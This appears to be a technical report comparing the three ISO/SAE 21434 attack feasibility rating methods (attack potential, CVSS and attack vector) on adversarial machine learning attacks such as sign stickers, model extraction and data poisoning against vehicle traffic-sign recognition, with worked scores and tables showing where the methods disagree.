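# ISO/SAE 21434 attack feasibility ratings compared on adversarial machine learning attacks

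## What an attack feasibility rating is and which machine learning attacks it must cover

ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, published it in August 2021 to replace an earlier SAE guideline, J3061. It applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, from concept to decommissioning. Its last clause describes threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure in which engineers work out what an attacker could do to a vehicle and how much harm would follow, and assign an attack feasibility rating, which records how easy the attack would be.

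ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines risk in terms of attack feasibility and impact. It defines attack feasibility as "the ease of successfully carrying out" the actions that make up an attack. A manufacturer that rates an attack as harder than it is may leave it untreated. The standard offers three ways to arrive at the rating. The first adds up points for the attacker's effort, the second uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws, and the third is based only on how close the attacker must get. Attacks on machine learning are a hard test for all three methods because some need no break-in. For example, an attacker may only need to put a printed sticker on a stop sign.

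### From asset to risk value

For example, a car may have a camera behind the windscreen that reads traffic signs. A neural network on the car's computer classifies each sign and passes the result to the functions that control speed and braking. Before the analysis, the engineers define the item, which is the standard's term for the component or set of components that implements a function of the vehicle. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023), this definition includes the item's boundary, functions, preliminary architecture and security assumptions, for instance that messages inside the car are encrypted.

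The first step is to identify the assets, the objects that have value. Here they include the network's output and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). Each asset has properties worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the loss of one can lead to a damage scenario, which ISO/SAE defines as an adverse consequence that affects a road user. If the output loses its integrity, the car may drive past a stop sign and hit another vehicle. Stealing the parameters fits the definition less well because it harms the manufacturer first, and a road user suffers only if somebody then uses them to prepare another attack.

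The engineers then identify threat scenarios, which are the potential causes of such a loss. For example, an attacker makes the car mistake a stop sign for another sign. The engineers also rate the impact of each damage scenario on road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) as severe, major, moderate or negligible. They derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. A collision at speed would plausibly count as severe. Abouelnaga and Jakobs note that a company may add categories if it can justify them, which would allow one for the manufacturer's own loss when somebody copies a model.

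One threat scenario usually has several attack paths, each a sequence of steps from the attacker's first access to the harm. For the stop sign, the attacker could put a printed pattern on the sign, or use the in-vehicle network to replace the classifier's message with a false one. Engineers find such paths from the top down, by splitting the attacker's goal into the ways of reaching it (an attack tree), or from the bottom up, by starting from known weaknesses.

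Each path then gets its own feasibility rating on a scale of four levels:

| Attack feasibility rating | Effort the attack path takes |
| --- | --- |
| High | Low |
| Medium | Medium |
| Low | High |
| Very low | Very high |

The scale measures ease, so a high rating means an easy attack. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe a rule for combining the ratings of several steps, which comes from EVITA, an earlier project on the security of in-vehicle networks. If the attacker must complete every step, the combined rating is that of the hardest step. If the attacker can choose between alternatives, it is that of the easiest one. Suppose that entering the in-vehicle network rates low and forging the message rates medium. The network path then rates low, because the attacker must do both. If the sticker path rates medium, the threat scenario rates medium. ISO/SAE 21434 also uses the highest feasibility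 rating when several paths lead to the same threat.

The table defines the levels only loosely. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, engineers at the consultancy exida) observes that the attack-potential method, which adds up points, defines the levels only implicitly through its scoring. "Medium" in that method means a sum within a certain range, while in the method based on distance it means a certain kind of access. Only the word "effort" connects the two meanings, and distance is at best an indirect measure of effort.

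Feasibility and impact together give the risk value, a whole number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). A company may calculate it with a formula of its own or read it from a matrix. The matrix below is an illustration, and another company could fill the cells differently:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low feasibility | Medium feasibility | High feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
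| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A severe impact and a medium feasibility rating give the misread stop sign a risk value of 4. Finally, the engineers decide how to treat the risk. They may, for example, reduce it with a protective measure or keep it and write down why.

### What the standard requires and what it recommends

Every provision in ISO/SAE 21434 has a label. The letters show whether it is a requirement (RQ), a recommendation (RC) or a permission (PM). The first number is the clause number, and the second is the provision's position within that clause. For example, RC-15-11 is a recommendation and the eleventh provision of clause 15.

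A company that wants to conform to ISO/SAE 21434 must carry out the analysis and rate its attack paths, but the standard only recommends how to rate them. Röttgermann and colleagues explain that RC-15-11 offers a choice between attack potential, CVSS and attack vector, which are covered by RC-15-12, RC-15-13 and RC-15-14 respectively. All three methods are equally in line with the standard. A company may also use another method, and many of those whose work the three engineers assessed used the threat levels of an older model, HEAVENS. The engineers advise caution in doing so. They regard the recommendations as the state of the technology, so they consider "these are only recommendations" a weak argument to make to an assessor.

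The details of the methods are in Annex G, which is even less binding. The contents list in the final draft of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) marks this annex, "Guidelines for attack feasibility rating", as informative, which in ISO's usage means that it gives guidance and contains no requirements. The point values, the thresholds between levels and the assignment of distances to levels are therefore examples that a company may adapt. Annex H, also informative, applies the TARA methods to a headlamp system, so engineers working on a neural network that reads signs have to work out for themselves how to apply the methods to it.

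### Type approval and the revision of the standard

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155, which entered into force on 22 January 2021, is legally binding. *Automotive Cybersecurity Regulatory Framework*, a paper on the new vehicle rules, describes two sets of requirements in the regulation, one for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system and one for the vehicles themselves. Manufacturers must meet both to get type approval, the official confirmation that a vehicle model may go on the market. Risk assessment falls under the management system, which is partly for managing cybersecurity risk, and a manufacturer that cannot show a working system does not get the approval.

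The regulation covers more than 60 countries, including those in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, according to a Tensor Auto press release, *Tensor Achieves ISO/SAE 21434 Cybersecurity Certification with Zero Non-Conformities by Applus+ IDIADA* (2026). Japan phased it in from July 2022 for new models that receive software updates over the air and from July 2024 for models already in production, according to 森脇 (2026), in *自動車サイバーセキュリティ法規対応を支援、AWSリファレンス第2版を無償公開…VicOne*.

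Regulators did not prescribe a rating method either. Driving Vision News' *Cybersecurity impacts and standards in modern vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as performance-based, meaning that they set what a manufacturer must achieve but not how. The standard fills that gap, and its TARA is the usual way to show that protective measures address actual threats. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) is described on ISO's catalogue page as "not legally mandatory" but increasingly a de facto requirement. A manufacturer can therefore need a feasibility rating to sell cars even though nobody has prescribed which of the three methods to use.

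The 2021 edition is still the published one. Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the joint ISO and SAE working group, presented the plan for its successor in December 2025 in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*. Industry had submitted its comments by August 2024, and the group settled the main questions of scope in November 2025. Krzeszewski expected drafting to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so the new edition would appear in 2029 at the earliest. The scope and structure are to stay the same. The new edition may include more guidance on carrying out a TARA, with at least two worked examples so that readers do not treat a single one as a blueprint. His outline contains no decision to drop any of the three methods or to rank them.

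A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is further along, though late. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it in the first quarter of 2026, but the German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles* (2026), still lists it as a draft, in an edition dated July 2026. It adds targeted attack feasibility, the rating that an attack should have once the protective measures are in place. Wooderson describes this as a way for a customer to tell a supplier how strong a measure has to be. The choice of rating method would then matter more, because a carmaker and a supplier who use different methods may mean different levels of protection by "very low".

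### Evasion, extraction and poisoning

Ordinary attacks on a car exploit faults in software, hardware or protocols. A neural network adds other weaknesses because its behaviour comes from statistical patterns in its training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021) surveyed these weaknesses for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre. Three classes of attack are relevant here.

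- An **evasion attack** changes what a trained model receives as input so that it gives a wrong output. It touches the vehicle at the sensors, when somebody alters the scene in front of the camera, or on the in-vehicle network, when somebody alters the image on its way to the computer.
- An **extraction attack** obtains a model's parameters or a working copy of its behaviour. It touches the on-board computer that holds the model, or a back-end server of the manufacturer that stores it or answers queries with it.
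- A **poisoning attack** alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves, either in general or only when a trigger appears, such as a small coloured square on a sign. It touches the training data and the servers that collect them, possibly long before anybody builds the car.

Attacks within one class can differ widely in the access they need. In their survey, Dede and colleagues illustrated two evasion attacks on a traffic-sign recognition system. The first changed every pixel of the image faintly, which made the system report more than 100 signs with high confidence where there were two. The second used a sticker-like patch to make the system read a "keep right" sign as "priority road". To change every pixel, an attacker needs access to the image data inside the car, whereas a patch could in principle be put on the sign itself without access to the vehicle. Dede and colleagues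 stressed that such attacks are complex to carry out, especially if people must not notice them, and that most of the evidence at the time came from theory and controlled experiments.

An attack's feasibility also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals and can calculate which change to an image will shift the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and has to try inputs and watch the results, or develop the pattern on a substitute model and hope it works on the real one. The two attacks take different amounts of work, even though the finished stickers may look much the same. Extraction can turn a black-box attack into a white-box one by giving the attacker a copy of the model. Copying the model may not harm any road user by itself, but it can then be the first step of an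 attack path that ends in a collision, and the TARA has to include it in that path.

Poisoning attacks tamper with training data, which normally sit on systems outside the vehicle, such as back-end servers. ISO/SAE 21434 excludes these systems from its scope, although engineers may consider them. Krzeszewski reports that the second edition will also exclude them and will refer to other standards instead. According to 森脇, the UN regulation is broader and requires a connected car to meet its criteria from the vehicle's own systems to the cloud services. A manufacturer could therefore leave poisoning out of its TARA without departing from the standard's stated scope, and still miss a way attackers could make its cars misread signs.

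In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied a TARA to such attacks on a camera-based perception module that detects objects and recognises traffic signs in highly automated cars. On a three-level feasibility scale, they rated a crafted object in the scene medium because it requires physical access, and a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road medium because it requires physical proximity. They rated manipulated images in the training data high, citing "easy injection". All three attacks received a high risk rating.

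These ratings are reasonable as first estimates, but they are hard to check. Pavlitska and colleagues name none of the Annex G methods and justify each level with only a short phrase. They also use inconsistent criteria, rating the two evasion attacks lower because of distance and the poisoning attack higher because of ease. An engineer who rated every attack by effort would consider how long it takes to get images into a manufacturer's training set unnoticed and how much the attacker must know about that set, and might rate poisoning as less feasible than the sticker attack. Pavlitska and colleagues do not rate extraction.

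Röttgermann and colleagues doubt that the three permitted methods agree even on ordinary attacks. They expect CVSS to differ from attack potential because its inputs come from general IT security, and attack vector to differ more because it considers only distance. They did not calculate these differences, and instead compared attack potential with HEAVENS. No published study seems to have applied all three methods to attacks on vehicle machine learning, so it is still unclear whether a sticker, a copied model or a poisoned image gets the same rating under all three. A difference of one level between two methods may be tolerable. The methods contradict each other when they rate one attack two or more levels apart or rank two attacks in opposite orders. The engineer's choice of method then helps decide which attack the manufacturer defends against first.

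## The attack-potential method

Engineers who use the attack-potential method choose a level for each of five factors, add up the points and read the feasibility rating from the sum. Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 gives example values, which Breier and Hou (2026) reproduce in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, a study of how the standard treats physical attacks on vehicle electronics:

| Factor | Levels and points |
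| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to one day 0, up to one week 1, up to one month 4, up to six months 17, more than six months 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

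A sum of 0 to 13 gives a high rating, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The points measure effort, so a higher sum means a less feasible attack. One of Breier and Hou's examples is a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of a chip's power supply that makes the chip skip a security check. The first person to try this on an unprotected chip needs up to a month (4), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4). Public information is enough (0), and the attacker owns the car, so access is unlimited (0). The sum is 14, which gives a medium rating.

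### Where the points come from

The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for laboratories that test the security of IT products before certification. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) is a free edition of the same method, and the board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that the two have the same content. A laboratory looks for ways to break a finished product and scores the effort each successful attack takes. A product fails the most demanding test level if an attack scored at 21 points succeeds. The five factors leave out the attacker's motivation, so their sum measures the effort an attack takes, not how likely somebody is to try it.

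A TARA team usually has less evidence than a laboratory, because it often rates a design before anyone can attack the product. Breier and Hou point out that the time and equipment an attack needs depend on the implementation, and that the team cannot determine them from the architecture. They therefore treat a very low rating as a claim that the component strongly resists attack, whether or not anyone has checked. The same applies to a neural network. The time an attacker needs to find a working sticker depends on the trained parameters, which may change each time the manufacturer retrains the network.

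The Common Criteria Maintenance Board calls its point values "not mathematically proven" and says that evaluators may need to adjust them to the technology. One of the two differences between Annex G and the board's tables is the number of rating bands. The board has two bands for the easiest attacks, 0 to 9 and 10 to 13, while Annex G has a single high band from 0 to 13. This high band is 14 points wide, compared with 6 points for medium and 5 for low. An attack that scores 1 point therefore gets the same rating as one that scores 13, but raising an attack's score from 19 to 25 moves it from medium to very low.

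### The jump between one month and six

The other difference is in elapsed time. The board's table rises in small steps after the first month: 7 points for up to two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five and 17 for six. Annex G gives 17 points for anything between one month and six, so an attack that takes five weeks gets 13 points more than one that takes four. The EVITA project also adapted the method for vehicles, but its scale gives only 10 points for the same range, according to Abouelnaga and Jakobs.

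How much the jump matters depends on the points from the other four factors. The following table is an illustrative calculation from the Annex G values, not a published result:

| Points from the other four factors | Rating if the attack takes up to one month | Rating if it takes up to six months | Levels lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | High | Medium | 1 |
| 3–7 | High | Low | 2 |
| 8–9 | High | Very low | 3 |
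| 10–15 | Medium | Very low | 2 |
| 16–20 | Low | Very low | 1 |
| 21 or more | Very low | Very low | 0 |

A sum of eight points before counting elapsed time is not unusual. A proficient attacker (3) with an easy window (1) and specialised equipment (4) reaches it. If the attack takes four weeks, the sum is 12 and the rating is high, but a fifth week raises the sum to 25 and lowers the rating to very low. For a severe impact, that extra week reduces the risk value in the example matrix above from 5 to 2. The five-week attack would get 15 points under the board's table and 18 under EVITA's, both in the medium band of Annex G.

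The jump can also make the rating of a multi-step attack depend on how the steps are combined. Suppose an attacker spends three weeks copying a model and three more weeks designing a sticker with the copy, and that the other factors again add up to 8 points for each step and for the whole path. Each step scores 12 points, which gives a high feasibility rating. Under the EVITA rule for combining steps, the path gets the rating of its hardest step, so its rating is also high. An engineer who adds up the time for the whole path gets six weeks, 25 points and a very low rating.

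No other factor can move a rating from high to very low by itself, since that takes at least 12 points and the next largest range, for knowledge of the item, is 11. A two-level shift can take fewer points. For example, raising the window of opportunity from moderate to difficult adds 6 points, which raises a sum of 19 to 25 and moves the rating from medium to very low. A dispute over one factor can therefore change a rating by two levels, the same difference that counts as a contradiction between two methods.

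### Reading the five factors for a neural network

The Common Criteria Maintenance Board defines elapsed time as the total time an attacker takes to find a weakness, develop an attack and carry it out. This includes training a substitute model, if the attacker needs one. If collecting images and training the substitute takes five weeks, and designing the sticker takes one, the six weeks add 17 points. Another analyst could object that the attacker can download a trained sign classifier and start on the sticker immediately, which would take a week and add 1 point. The board tells evaluators to assume the worst case for time, which favours the shorter estimate if the downloaded model is similar enough to the car's for the sticker to work on both.

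The board notes that equipment and expertise may replace time. For example, if training takes eight weeks on one graphics processor (GPU) and the work divides perfectly, eight GPUs finish it in one week. Elapsed time then drops from 17 points to 1. Even if the larger machine counts as specialised equipment, the attack's total score is 12 points lower.

Annex G's levels do not make clear whether GPUs are standard equipment. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists a high-end GPU card as standard in its smart-card certification guide, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The guide treats equipment with a purchase price of up to €10,000 as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised and anything above that as bespoke. One card therefore adds 0 points. A server with eight cards may well cost more than €10,000 and add 4 points, although an analyst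 could argue that it is still standard because anyone can rent one by the hour. ENISA counts cloud services as equipment, but its price limits refer to buying.

Software counts as equipment too. Simple attack scripts are standard, more extensive attack programs are specialised, and very sophisticated software that must be specially written is bespoke. An attacker who writes a new program for optimising stickers could therefore get 7 points for equipment on top of the points for the months and skill needed to write it. ENISA avoids this double counting by letting evaluators rate complex software either as bespoke equipment or through time and expertise.

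For expertise, the smart-card guide distinguishes experts, who can invent an attack or implement a newly published one from the paper, from proficient attackers, who follow an available procedure and adjust its settings. By this test, someone who rebuilds a sticker attack from its mathematical description is an expert (6), and someone who runs the researchers' published code on new photographs is proficient (3). A person who only prints the finished image is a layman (0). The multiple-experts level (8) requires expertise in strictly different fields. It would fit an attack path in which one specialist reads a model out of a chip and another uses it to design the sticker, but not a team of three machine learning researchers.

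Knowledge of the item is harder to apply because the term is used for two different things. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras and image processing, rates feasibility with factors from ISO/SAE 21434 and translates this one into white-box, grey-box and black-box knowledge. That translation measures how much of the model the attacker must know, whereas the board's definition concerns how closely the developer guards the information. A white-box attack needs all the parameters, but if the manufacturer uses a public model unchanged, those parameters are public and the factor scores 0 points. If the manufacturer has retrained a public model on its own images, the board's guidance would allow a value between 0 and 3, the range it suggests for public designs that a developer has altered.

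Knowledge of a model that the manufacturer trained itself can be rated in two ways. If only the perception team has access to the parameters, they count as confidential (7). However, every car of that type carries a copy. Breier and Hou would rate the knowledge as public (0) unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and cannot recover it from a spare unit of the same type. The effort of recovering it then counts under time, expertise and equipment. An analyst who includes the weeks spent on extraction and also adds 7 points for secrecy counts the same obstacle twice.

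The window of opportunity depends on what the attacker must have access to. The board calls it unlimited when the attack needs no particular opportunity or carries no risk of detection. It is easy when the attacker needs access for less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, moderate for less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and difficult beyond either limit. An attack on a neural network can involve three different places:

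- **The vehicle.** An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign never touches the victim's car, so access to it is unnecessary (0). To extract a model, the attacker can buy a car or a spare control unit, which also gives unlimited access. Someone who must get into a stranger's parked car has a difficult window (10) in Breier and Hou's scheme.
- **The road.** Sticking something on a sign takes minutes, which makes the window easy (1). If the sticker has to stay there for two weeks until the intended victim drives past, and a road worker could remove it in the meantime, moderate (4) is just as defensible.
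- **The training pipeline.** If the manufacturer collects images from public websites, an attacker can upload altered ones at any time (0). If the attacker needs access to the manufacturer's own storage for more than a month, the window is difficult (10).

Kühr and colleagues instead define the window of opportunity as the distance between the attacker's equipment and the victim, for example less than 1 metre or less than 10 metres. This suits a laser aimed at a camera but is of little use for a sticker that stays on a sign after the attacker has left. They also leave elapsed time out of their criteria, so their ratings avoid the jump at one month but ignore the factor that can add the most points. According to Breier and Hou, industry critics single out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently.

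None of the five factors measures how often an attack works, although a sticker may fool a camera from one angle and fail from another. The board acknowledges that its basic model leaves out reliance on unlikely chance events, but it lets evaluators use them to justify a different rating. Breier and Hou's method counts the repeatability of a hardware fault under elapsed time, since an unreliable attack needs more attempts. That works if the attacker wants one particular car to miss a sign. If any car will do, each passing car is another attempt, so a low success rate matters little to the attacker.

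### First attacker and follower

Developing an attack takes much more work than repeating it. The same attack can therefore get any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who carries it out and what access they have. Breier and Hou illustrate this with a strong electromagnetic pulse that makes a control unit accept manipulated software. The first attacker needs up to six months to find the right position and moment for the pulse (17), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4). Public knowledge and unlimited access add 0, so the sum is 27 and the feasibility rating is very low. A follower has the published procedure and needs only up to a week (1), which reduces the sum to 11 and raises the rating to high. If the follower is a workshop employee with a moderate window of opportunity (4), the sum is 15 and the rating is medium. For an outsider with a difficult window (10), the sum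 is 21 and the rating is low.

The contrast can be even greater for a sticker, because the first attacker produces an image file that others can print. Suppose the first attacker is an expert (6) who works for three months (17) with public information (0), an easy window of opportunity (1) and standard equipment (0). The sum is 24, so the rating is low. A follower who downloads and prints the file needs an afternoon (0), no expertise (0), public information (0), an easy window (1) and a printer (0). The sum is 1, so the rating is high. These levels are assumed for illustration. The 23-point difference comes entirely from the time and expertise that the follower doesn't need.

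Annex G does not require engineers to state which of the two people their rating assumes. Breier and Hou note that engineers are to rate elapsed time against what experts know at the time of the rating. A rating can therefore become outdated as soon as somebody publishes the attack, even though the car has not changed.

Smart-card certification deals with this by scoring the attack twice. The rules come from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), on which ENISA based its guide. The evaluators first score identification, the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works. They assume that this phase produces a script with step-by-step instructions. They then score exploitation, in which a different attacker uses the script on another copy of the product. Each phase has its own points, as the values for elapsed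 time show:

| Elapsed time | Identification | Exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than one week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than one month | 3 | 6 |
| More than one month | 5 | 8 |

A long exploitation phase scores higher than an equally long identification phase, presumably because every later attacker has to repeat it. The steps between scores are also much more even than in Annex G. The number of product samples replaces the window of opportunity, partly because some attacks succeed only on some copies or destroy them. The evaluators add the identification and exploitation scores, so the total still includes the first attacker's work.

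On this scale, the first attacker in the sticker example gets 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for standard equipment, a total of 11. The follower gets 3 for time and 2 for equipment, a total of 5, so the whole attack scores 16. Annex G's bands can't be used to rate that sum, because the smart-card method has its own tables and values, as noted by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips. But the evaluation still shows that the follower contributes only 5 of the 16 points.

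Two further rules in ENISA's guide are relevant to neural networks. After a date that the certification body sets, evaluators who reapply a new type of attack to other products no longer count the time and expertise spent inventing it. If the first attacker obtains a secret master key that all copies of a product share, exploitation gets no points. The parameters of a sign classifier resemble such a key when every car of a type runs the same network, because once one attacker has extracted and published them, others do not need to repeat the extraction.

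Breier and Hou go further than the smart-card rules and propose rating only the follower. They argue that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, and that procedures and extracted secrets become available to others in that time. They allow an exception if there is evidence that an attacker has to repeat the preparatory work on each unit. They also base the window of opportunity on whoever has the widest access among the people who could cause the damage. If all units share a secret, that is someone with a spare unit and unlimited time.

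The proposal suits printed stickers well, since a file is easier to pass on than a laboratory procedure. Its main assumption is that attackers share what they find. ENISA makes the same assumption for exploitation but calls it a worst case, because criminals who attack for profit may not want to help their rivals. If a software update retrains the network and changes it enough that the old sticker fails, the follower has to search for a new one, which is closer to the work of a first attack. Breier and Hou make an exception for work that an attacker must repeat for each unit. A manufacturer could reasonably extend that exception to each version of a model, but only after testing old stickers against the new version. Breier and Hou developed their reference values for hardware attacks and say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation.

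Rating the follower also makes the width of the high band more of a problem. The sticker follower scores 1 point and a follower who needs a month (4), expert skill (6) and an easy window (1) scores 11, but both get a high rating. The risk matrix uses only the level, so a manufacturer that wants to defend against the easier attack first has to keep the sums as well.

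## The attack-vector and CVSS methods

The attack-vector method needs only one judgement, the kind of access an attacker must have. Annex G assigns one rating to each of four kinds, as Breier and Hou report. The examples in the middle column are illustrative:

| Attack vector | Example of access | Attack feasibility rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Reaching a control unit over the internet | High |
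| Adjacent | Connecting by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi from nearby | Medium |
| Local | Getting the car to read a prepared file | Low |
| Physical | Opening a control unit and attaching a probe | Very low |

The four categories come from CVSS. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, issued by FIRST, the US non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, gives remote attacks a higher score because more people could attempt them. An attack on a circuit board, for example, is open only to people who can get hold of the board. Annex G instead uses the categories to rate effort. Attacks that more people could attempt often take less effort, but an attack over the internet can take a team of experts a year, and reading a chip through an open debug port can take an afternoon.

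The attack-vector method requires no estimates of time, skill or equipment, so two engineers who agree on the point of entry always get the same rating. Its disadvantage is that protective measures don't change the rating unless they change the kind of access. In Breier and Hou's example, a cryptographic key shared by a whole fleet gets the same very low rating whether it lies behind an open debug port or inside a laboratory-tested security chip.

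Breier and Hou also used all three methods to rate four attacks on unprotected vehicle hardware, ranging from reading data through an open debug port to the electromagnetic pulse described above. For a follower with a spare control unit, the attack-potential sums were between 3 and 11, so all four attacks rated high. The attack-vector and CVSS methods rated all four very low, the opposite end of the scale.

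The attack vector can also affect how thoroughly a company tests a component. Annex E of the standard describes four cybersecurity assurance levels, CAL1 to CAL4, which set how rigorous the security work has to be, and gives an example that derives the level from impact and attack vector. According to Breier and Hou, a physical vector leads to CAL1 for a moderate or major impact and CAL2 for a severe one, the lowest level for each impact. A company that follows both examples would assume that physical attacks are hard and would do the least work to check that assumption.

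### The CVSS formula and its weights

A full CVSS score combines the impact of a software flaw with how easily an attacker can exploit it. A TARA rates impact separately, so the CVSS method in Annex G uses only the exploitability part:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Röttgermann and colleagues note that the standard refers to version 3.1 of CVSS, in which the four metrics have these weights:

| Metric | Values and weights |
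| --- | --- |
| Attack vector (V) | network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (C) | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (P) | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (U) | none 0.85, required 0.62 |

Complexity is low if the attacker can expect the attack to work every time. It is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, or if the attacker must first put in measurable effort. Privileges are the access rights the attacker needs beforehand, which can be none, an ordinary user's, or an administrator's. User interaction is required if somebody other than the attacker has to do something, such as install a program.

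The metrics are multiplied, so each one lowers E by a fixed proportion. High complexity lowers it by 43 percent compared with low complexity. Having to be within radio range, needing a user account and needing a user's help all have the weight 0.62, so each lowers E by 27 percent.

Annex G divides the possible values of E into four bands of almost equal width:

| E | Attack feasibility rating |
| --- | --- |
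| 2.96–3.89 | High |
| 2.00–2.95 | Medium |
| 1.06–1.99 | Low |
| up to 1.05 | Very low |

Breier and Hou confirm the bound of 1.05. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues, 2022) gives a worked example for the upper bands. An attacker joins the open Wi-Fi network of a test vehicle and sends false braking commands, which causes a rear-end collision. Access is adjacent (0.62), complexity is low (0.77), and the attacker needs no privileges (0.85) and no user interaction (0.85). E is 2.835, which Ebrahimi and colleagues rate as medium under Annex G.

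Neither source confirms the exact bounds of 2.00 and 2.96. Small errors in them would not affect the comparison below, because no combination of the weights in the table gives a value between 1.84 and 2.06 or between 2.84 and 3.88. The bound of 1.05 matters more because two combinations give 1.048.

### What the formula leaves out

The CVSS method has no metric for how long an attack takes, what equipment it needs or how skilled the attacker must be. Preparation can raise the complexity from low to high, but FIRST says in a footnote that the amount of effort makes no difference. An afternoon of preparation therefore has the same effect on E as a year. In the attack-potential method, extending the work from four weeks to five can add 13 points.

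FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the weakness, so the CVSS rating is closer to a rating of the follower than of the first attacker. The match isn't exact, because an attack may still need preparation each time somebody repeats it. CVSS has a separate metric for whether working attack code is available, which would distinguish an unpublished sticker attack from one that anybody can download. That metric belongs to the temporal group, which covers things that change over time, and the Annex G formula doesn't include it.

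FIRST's rules on the attacker's knowledge are difficult to apply to a white-box attack on a neural network. FIRST rates attack complexity as high when, for example, the attacker must collect shared secrets or details of the target's configuration, but it excludes detailed knowledge of the vulnerable component from the metric. The network's parameters could count as a secret to be collected first, which would make complexity high, or as knowledge of the component, which would not affect it. The second reading seems closer to the text, since the parameters are part of the component. Under that reading, keeping the parameters confidential would not lower the feasibility rating unless the TARA treats extraction as a separate step.

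CVSS was also designed to score individual weaknesses, whereas a TARA rates whole attack paths. The path in the Wi-Fi example has two weaknesses, an open network and a control unit that accepts commands without checking the sender. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the path one score and base the vector on the first step. That is reasonable when the second step is easy. If it were hard, an engineer would have to include the difficulty in the complexity metric or score the steps separately and combine the results.

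### A ceiling for each kind of access

The vector limits the rating an attack can get. E is largest when the other three metrics have their easiest values, so that C × P × U = 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.556. Multiplying this by 8.22 gives 4.57, and multiplying again by the weight of each vector gives the maximum:

| Attack vector | Calculation | Maximum E | Highest possible rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
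| Network | 4.57 × 0.85 | 3.89 | High |
| Adjacent | 4.57 × 0.62 | 2.84 | Medium |
| Local | 4.57 × 0.55 | 2.52 | Medium |
| Physical | 4.57 × 0.20 | 0.91 | Very low |

Breier and Hou report the same four maxima. An attack that requires physical access always rates very low, however simple it is. Only a network attack can rate high, and only if every other metric has its easiest value, because a single harder value lowers E to 2.84 or less.

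One weight limits the rating of physical attacks. If physical access had a weight of 0.24 instead of 0.20, the easiest physical attack would score 1.10 and rate low. FIRST chose the weights for scoring software flaws. Assuming that few attackers can physically reach the server may be reasonable in an office network, but cars are parked on public streets, and anyone can buy a used control unit.

### All 48 combinations

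The four metrics can be combined in 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 ways. The table below shows how many combinations receive each CVSS rating and how many of those get the same rating from the attack-vector method. These counts were calculated from the weights and bands above and are not a published result.

| Vector | Attack-vector rating | CVSS high | CVSS medium | CVSS low | CVSS very low | Same rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
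| Network | High | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 of 12 |
| Adjacent | Medium | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 of 12 |
| Local | Low | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 of 12 |
| Physical | Very low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 of 12 |
| All | | 1 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 20 of 48 |

The methods agree on 20 combinations, but 12 of these are physical attacks, which both methods always give the same rating. Of the remaining 36, they agree on only 8. CVSS gives the lower rating in 27 cases and the higher rating in one, a local attack with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. CVSS gives that attack a score of 2.52, which is a medium rating, while the attack-vector method rates it low.

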